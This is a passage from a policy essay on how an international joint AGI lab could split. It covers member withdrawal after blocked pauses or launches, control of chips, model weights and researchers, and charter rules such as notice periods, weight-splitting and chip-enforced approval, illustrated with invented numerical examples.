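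The landmine ban is a poor guide to either a blocked pause or a blocked launch. The states that left the CCW wanted restraint, and much of the benefit stayed on their own territory. Members that leave after a blocked pause also want restraint, but stopping their own research does not protect them from a system that someone else builds. After a blocked launch, the members that leave want to build something and the blocker wants restraint, which is closer to France's departure from the joint fighter project in 1985.

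The formula for deciding whether to wait or leave gives a rough sense of the difference, using invented numbers. As before, W is the value of what a member could get with everyone's agreement, here 10. Going alone brings a gain of v and a loss of c, and a gain that comes a year later is worth only a fraction d as much.

| Situation | v | c | d | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked launch, capable state, no rival close behind | 9 | 2 | 0.9 | Leave, unless the block has more than about a 26% chance of lifting each year |
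| Blocked launch, capable state, in a race | 9 | 2 | 0.5 | Leave at once, even if the block would lift next year |
| Blocked launch, state without an AI industry | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | Stay |
| Blocked pause, leading state | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Stay |

The second row is the most worrying because delay does more harm in a race, so even a short block is enough to drive a capable member out. That row assumes that being a year late halves the value of the system, and nobody knows whether it does. A government that expects AI to change the world gradually would use a higher value of d and tolerate a longer block.

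Members that fail to get a pause may also have a better option than leaving. If every new training run needs consensus, they can block the next one, and the members that want to build must then decide whether to leave. So under a consensus rule, members that want to build are more likely to leave than members that want to pause. The exception is a system already in use, which keeps running unless the members agree to withdraw it.

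The cautious members would not have this option under Forethought's plan, because the United States could continue training with its own majority. They could still object to deployment, but a lab can use a powerful model internally, for instance to speed up its own research, without releasing it.

### What a departing member would need

The members that left older projects needed an industry, money and results they could take with them. For a joint AI lab, the equivalents are chips, people, model weights and time.

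Chips are the hardest to replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Its most advanced production lines depend on the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuits. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and the United States controls their export.

The United States tightened its export controls on AI chips again on 16 November 2026. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a news report reposted by HeadTopics, says shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The stated aim was to stop Chinese firms from using data centres in those countries. A government that left an American-led lab to build its own might face similar restrictions. In Forethought's plan, one benefit of membership is the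 right to buy the most advanced chips.

The cost depends on how far a departing member wants to go. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. Many governments could afford 100,000 of these chips, which would cost roughly $3 billion at that price, before buildings, electricity and staff. Running at half their maximum speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight months. Members of Forethought's project would need its approval for any larger run.

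Keeping up with the leaders would be harder. Forethought expects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, around ten times the estimated cost of the whole abandoned Franco-German fighter programme. It also wants the joint project to pay for runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. If the lab had this much money, even a rich member that left would fall behind, unless it had learned methods that made its own training cheaper.

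A state that had to start without chips or suppliers would need much longer than eight months. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if governments had dismantled the existing chips and factories. A joint lab would not require dismantling them, so its members would face a shorter delay, but a state cut off from both TSMC and ASML could come close to that situation.

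Few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. MAGIC would bind its scientists with secrecy agreements and bar them from similar work after they left, but a government that had quit the lab would be unlikely to enforce those terms against its own citizens. In Forethought's plan, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the system. All three are American or American-owned, so if the United States left, its contractors would probably go with it, whereas most of the engineers would stay if Japan or Germany left.

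A joint AI lab would differ from a shared reactor or satellite mainly because model weights are a file that can be copied. A member with a copy could leave with the whole system while the others kept theirs, whereas Intelsat's members could recover only money when they left.

For this reason Forethought would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. A full copy is also useless without enough computers to run it. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and the other half would be spread over as many as eight other founding states.

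### Reasons to stay

Most members of a joint AI lab would have no AI industry of their own to fall back on if they left. European governments were in a similar position in the early 1960s, when they considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat. Forethought found that they realised European technology was not good enough and decided to negotiate the best terms they could get. A state without its own industry may complain about a blocked decision for years and still have no better choice than to stay.

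Even the strongest members depend on others for chips. Forethought points out that the United States relies more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. If it left or refused to join, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, or to sell them to China instead. Allies could also threaten to pool their money in an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker.

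Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely now. It argues that they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was near, and that they might not need to be very credible because the allies would be asking for so little. The second argument is weaker when the allies want something large, such as stopping a deployment that the United States considers vital, because they would then need a strong threat. A supplier that refused to sell would also lose one of its biggest customers and invite retaliation.

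A rival project would also be hard to hide. Scher and colleagues write that a data centre with more than 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent, is usually large and recognisable in satellite images. A training run on 100,000 H100s would use ten times that many. Supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers could also reveal a rival project. The remaining members would probably learn of a serious one before it finished, and have some time to offer concessions or impose sanctions.

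This reassurance weakens as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a task that took 100,000 chips would take about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three. Satellites can't easily spot a site with only 3,700 chips. Detection also does not stop a state that is willing to leave openly.

Finally, a split would probably start a race. Forethought's main reason for a joint project is that a temporary monopoly on AGI would give its developers room to slow down, and it considers even pauses of a few months at a time hugely valuable. If a member left to escape a block, it and the remaining members would all lose that room. Scher and colleagues also warn that if one country withdrew to race ahead, others might follow.

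Fear of a race can hold a lab together as long as each member believes the others will stay. If one member suspects that another is preparing to leave, the same fear gives it a reason to leave first. Building up a national chip stock or moving engineers home could look like such preparation, even if the government meant it only as a precaution.

### Which members could leave

The reasons to stay in a joint lab are strong for most states but fairly weak for the United States and China. If either left, it would return to roughly what it has today, which is national companies working under national rules. The table gives a rough judgement of the options, based on the assets each group holds now.

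| Members | What they hold | After a blocked launch | After a blocked pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading companies, chip design, the most money | Could continue alone within months | Could stop its own companies and gain perhaps half a year |
| China | Its own companies and engineers, but limited access to the best chips | Could continue alone, more slowly | Could stop its own companies, with little effect on American ones |
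| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | Essential parts of the chip supply chain | Could build a rival together, but only over years | Could slow the others by withholding supplies |
| United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Researchers and some money | Would depend on a partner | Little effect |
| Most other states | Little that the lab needs | Could only join another group's project | No effect |

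Leaving after a blocked pause does little good, except when supplier states do it. Their own restraint would not matter much, but they could make it harder for anyone else to continue. The effect would be slow because the chips already in data centres would keep working. Taiwan would have the most power to do this, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

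The kind of split would therefore depend on who founded the lab. If the founders included both the United States and China, a blocked launch could produce two complete projects. The Americans would have the better chips, and both sides would know the other's methods. If the founders were the United States and its allies, a blocked launch would more likely produce one strong American project and a group of former partners that still needed access to its systems. The allies' veto would be weaker than it appears from the voting rules, because the United States could get round it by leaving, and the allies would have to consider that before using it.

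Smaller states could try to keep a place in both camps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American coalition, in June 2026 and then became a founder of WAICO, the Chinese organisation, whose agreement allows this. But Kommersant reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries that also join WAICO could lose their place in Pax Silica. The warning is still a draft, and Kazakhstan will probably be the first to learn whether the United States will act on it.

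## What rules could make a split less likely or less dangerous?

A joint AI lab's charter can make blocked decisions easier to settle and can set what a member takes when it leaves, but it cannot change which members are able to build an advanced system alone. Most of the rules below come from treaties and projects that states have already used to get around a blocking member.

### Getting past a blocked decision

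The simplest rule is to put a blocked decision to a vote after a set time, much as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty arranged before their last conference. A lab's members might seek consensus on a training run for 60 days and then decide by a two-thirds majority. Members that want the run would have a reason to stay. But members that expect to win the vote have less reason to bargain, and a capable member that loses may leave.

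Deciding by vote instead of consensus makes it easier to start a new run, but also easier to stop a system that is already running. Requiring consensus is more dangerous when the decision is whether to stop. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a paper on controls built into AI chips, point out that if every party must agree to a new restriction, the party most willing to take risks sets the limit for all. A charter could therefore require two-thirds of the votes to start a run but only one-third to pause one. A small group could abuse that power, so each pause should lapse after perhaps 30 days unless a majority renews it.

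Another rule could follow the model of the WTO's interim appeal arrangement, the MPIA. It is meant to last only until the Appellate Body works again, which makes it easier to accept for governments that want that body back. In a joint lab, members might fail to agree on who sits on the safety board, leaving nobody to approve anything. A reserve panel, chosen before any dispute, could serve until they fill the seats. However, a member that prefers the reserve panel could keep the board empty.

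Temporary terms can also be hard to replace. Forethought wants permanent arrangements to replace its draft treaty within five years of AGI being developed, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. The United States accepted a smaller share of the votes when Intelsat's members replaced their interim agreement, but Intelsat needed ground stations in other countries. A government that already had AGI might need its partners much less.

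Optional programmes, which the European Space Agency uses, let a member stay out of a project without stopping it. They would suit a lab whose members disagreed about, for example, paying for a medical model. They would help little if a member thought a training run was dangerous, because that member would face the danger whether or not it took part.

The last rule of this kind would set the conditions for the lab to start. The landmine ban needed any 40 ratifications, but a lab needs chips and engineers, so its founders would have to count capacity instead of states. The charter might enter into force once its members held a certain share of the world's AI computing power. But if one state held half of that power, any threshold above half would give that state a veto over the launch, even if the charter didn't name it. With a lower threshold, the lab could open without that state and might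 end up competing with it.

### Notice before leaving

Intelsat required its members to consult before starting a rival system. That mattered little for satellites, but in AI a delay of some months could be a large part of a lead. A similar duty in a joint lab would give the other members time to offer better terms, or to start racing. A member could still keep its plans secret, so the others would also need ways to detect large training runs.

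Proposals differ on how much notice a departing member should give. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for a treaty that caps the computing power used in training, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in the study he cites. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a state outside the treaty that has bought enough chips to train at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, so that the remaining members can make sure the departing one will be unable to build dangerous systems.

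A short withdrawal period protects the departing member from outsiders, but a long one protects the remaining members from the departing member. A lab needs a short period less than Finke's treaty does, because a working lab would itself stay ahead of outsiders, though a blocked lab might not.

Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, members of such a treaty may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A powerful member could still leave, and the others would have no treaty rules on notice, model weights or chips to invoke.

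The landmine ban also forbids members from leaving during a war. A lab's charter could similarly stop any withdrawal from taking effect during an emergency pause, when fear of a race would be greatest. Members that expected a crisis might then leave before it began, as Finland left the landmine ban while at peace. A majority could also keep a member from leaving by declaring one emergency after another, so the rule would need a time limit. Finke thinks an outsider close to overtaking the members might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, the argument Ukraine used to suspend the landmine ban. If he is right, a member could claim a legal way out in the kind of crisis the rule was meant for.

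### Who keeps the weights and the chips

A lab could own its weights and chips, as Intelsat owned its satellites, but ownership gives little protection if a government can seize the building that houses them.

Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders protects a stored model better than a running one, because chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Aarne and Petrie warn that breaking into just one device may be enough to extract a model from a protected system.

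*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to train and run a model without giving anyone a full copy. Each participant's computers hold and process only part of the model. The parts keep changing in a way that leaves the model working normally but prevents pieces collected at different times from fitting together. A member that left would take only a useless fragment. But it might have learned enough from taking part to build a model that performs as well, and a member that supplied most of the computers would hold most of the parts.

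A departing member could also keep using a model without getting its weights. Aarne and Petrie suggest that one state could share a model with another state's protected chips, which would run it privately but not reveal the weights or let anyone remove the safeguards. The first state could not take the model back. This might make leaving less bitter, and the member would lose only future models.

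Computing power is harder to divide. Forethought would put kill switches in the lab's data centres and give the leaders of every founding member access to them, mainly in case the United States tried to take over the centres after creating AGI. But if any founder could use the switches alone, each would have a veto over everything the lab did, whatever the voting rules. Scher and colleagues mention the option of putting the chips in third countries that could confiscate or destroy them if a member withdrew, though someone would then need to monitor the host countries too.

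### Approval that the chips enforce

Several members can also share control over each training run. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors could refuse a run or demand changes to it, and the treaty's technical staff could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. Shared control works only while the host government lets the inspectors in and obeys them.

Governments could instead build the approval into the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme in which each AI chip has a second processor that checks its work against a set of rules. It would operate as follows:

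1. A small group of major states or blocs, the approvers, each hold a secret key for signing new rules.
2. The chip accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them.
3. Each set of rules expires, for example after three months.
4. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current ones.
5. If they do not extend them, the chip shuts down or falls back to a stricter baseline, which still allows small computations and perhaps the use of models already judged safe.

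Without the fourth step, any approver could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. In the worst case, a state that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips could refuse, and only its rivals' chips would stop. If a single approver could extend the rules, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes both harder, but with only three approvers, two could still threaten the third with a shutdown.

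Aarne and Petrie also see a case for keeping each approver's power to halt everything. Advanced AI could affect everyone, so perhaps nobody should develop it without the consent of all the major powers. The veto would be more practical if it covered only chips used for research, while chips running existing models kept working under the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, even with the baseline. They also expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions.

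*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a related scheme in which AI chips drop to 1% of their normal performance when their licence expires. Today's chips have no such licences, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says makers cannot add them later unless the chips already contain certain firmware. A lab could order chips with the controls, but new chips usually take years to design and manufacture, according to the first paper. The members' companies would also still own older chips.

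*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats adoption as a bigger obstacle than engineering, because it is unclear why the leading AI states would put such controls in their own chips. Aarne and Petrie add that a shared project would not itself need the controls, whose main use would be to show that nobody was building a rival system elsewhere.

If states did adopt the controls, leaving would take much longer. A state could not rewrite the rules alone, so it would first have to make or buy chips without the controls. It could not skip this delay, which would give the other states time to react.

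### One refusal under three charters

Suppose a lab has five members. A has the leading AI companies, and B has weaker ones. C makes chipmaking equipment, and D and E contribute money and researchers. A, C, D and E want the lab to train a new system, but B refuses because it fears that A will use the system against it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new system is worth 10 to A, a year's delay cuts the value of anything by 30%, and B has a 20% chance of giving way each year. A's place in the blocked lab is then worth about 3.2, by the waiting formula used earlier for blocked treaties.

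| Charter | What happens to the run | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus; every member has a copy of the weights and can leave at once | Blocked | A |
| Four of the five can approve after 60 days; nobody has a full copy; a year's notice | Goes ahead | B |
| All five must approve, and the chips enforce this; three can extend the current rules | Blocked, but other work continues | Nobody at first |

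Under the first charter, A can build the system alone. It would gain 8 and lose 2 by doing so, a net gain of 6, so it leaves. B's objection was to A, so B has no reason to block the remaining four. They may start their own run, in which case B's refusal will have led to two competing projects.

Under the second charter, the 60-day delay lowers the run's value to A only slightly, to about 9.4, so A stays. B has a share in a system it fears, and it values that share at 1. A programme of its own would be worth 5 and cost 3, for a gain of 2. B can't begin that programme until its year's notice ends, which reduces the gain to 1.4. This is still more than 1, so B leaves. B might stay if the charter gave it a veto over military uses of the system, because it never objected to the run itself.

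The third charter assumes that all the chips A can easily get carry the controls. Replacing them would take A three years and cost 5, so leaving is worth about 1. A stays unless it thinks B has less than about a 5% chance of giving way each year. If A still had enough older chips without the controls, it could leave much sooner.

### How hard should leaving be?

The third charter is best at keeping the lab together, but A might never have signed it. A can build the system alone for a net value of 6. Under the first charter, A can always go back to doing that, so it risks nothing by joining. Under the third, a block leaves A with 3.2, so joining is worthwhile only if A thinks the chance of a block is below about 59%. The chance would reach that level if each of the other four members had an independent one-in-five chance of blocking.

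Longer notice has a similar effect. Adding a year's notice to the first charter would cut the value of leaving from 6 to 4.2, and A would still leave. Two years' notice would cut it to 2.9, and A would stay if it obeyed the notice rule. But two years' notice would also make A more cautious about joining.

Finke makes the same point about treaties that limit AI. Governments may quickly change their minds about AI's risks and benefits, so they will want a plausible way out. A treaty that takes away too much of their freedom makes them less likely to join and more likely to break it. Scher and colleagues propose strict terms. A state that withdraws would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the other members could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A state with a large AI industry would put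 that industry at risk by joining.

Leaving can also be too easy. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that have agreed not to race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth U, while losing it or causing a catastrophe is worth 0. If r is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first bloc to defect wins if it does not, keeping the agreement is better when:

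U × (1 − r) × w < 1

With U = 1.5 and r = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as w is below about 0.74. With U = 2, the limit falls to about 0.56. In the model, losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe, so the model can understate how tempting racing is.

A charter mostly affects w. Longer notice periods and dividing the model weights among members reduce the head start of a member that leaves. Controls built into the chips usually reduce it too, but a member that got around them could race while the others were still bound. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that relied on checking compliance would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips, because the other members could respond as soon as they detected a violation.

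A charter could also make leaving harder in stages. Finke recommends that his treaty start with a fixed period in which members could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances, while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. A fixed term would make joining a lab less risky, but every member would know when it ended and could stockpile chips for that date. The founders could instead tie the terms of exit to what a member has received. A member could leave on short notice until the lab shared its first important results, and after that it would have to give a year's notice and leave the weights behind. A cautious government could then try membership before committing, although the lab might lose members just before its work became valuable.
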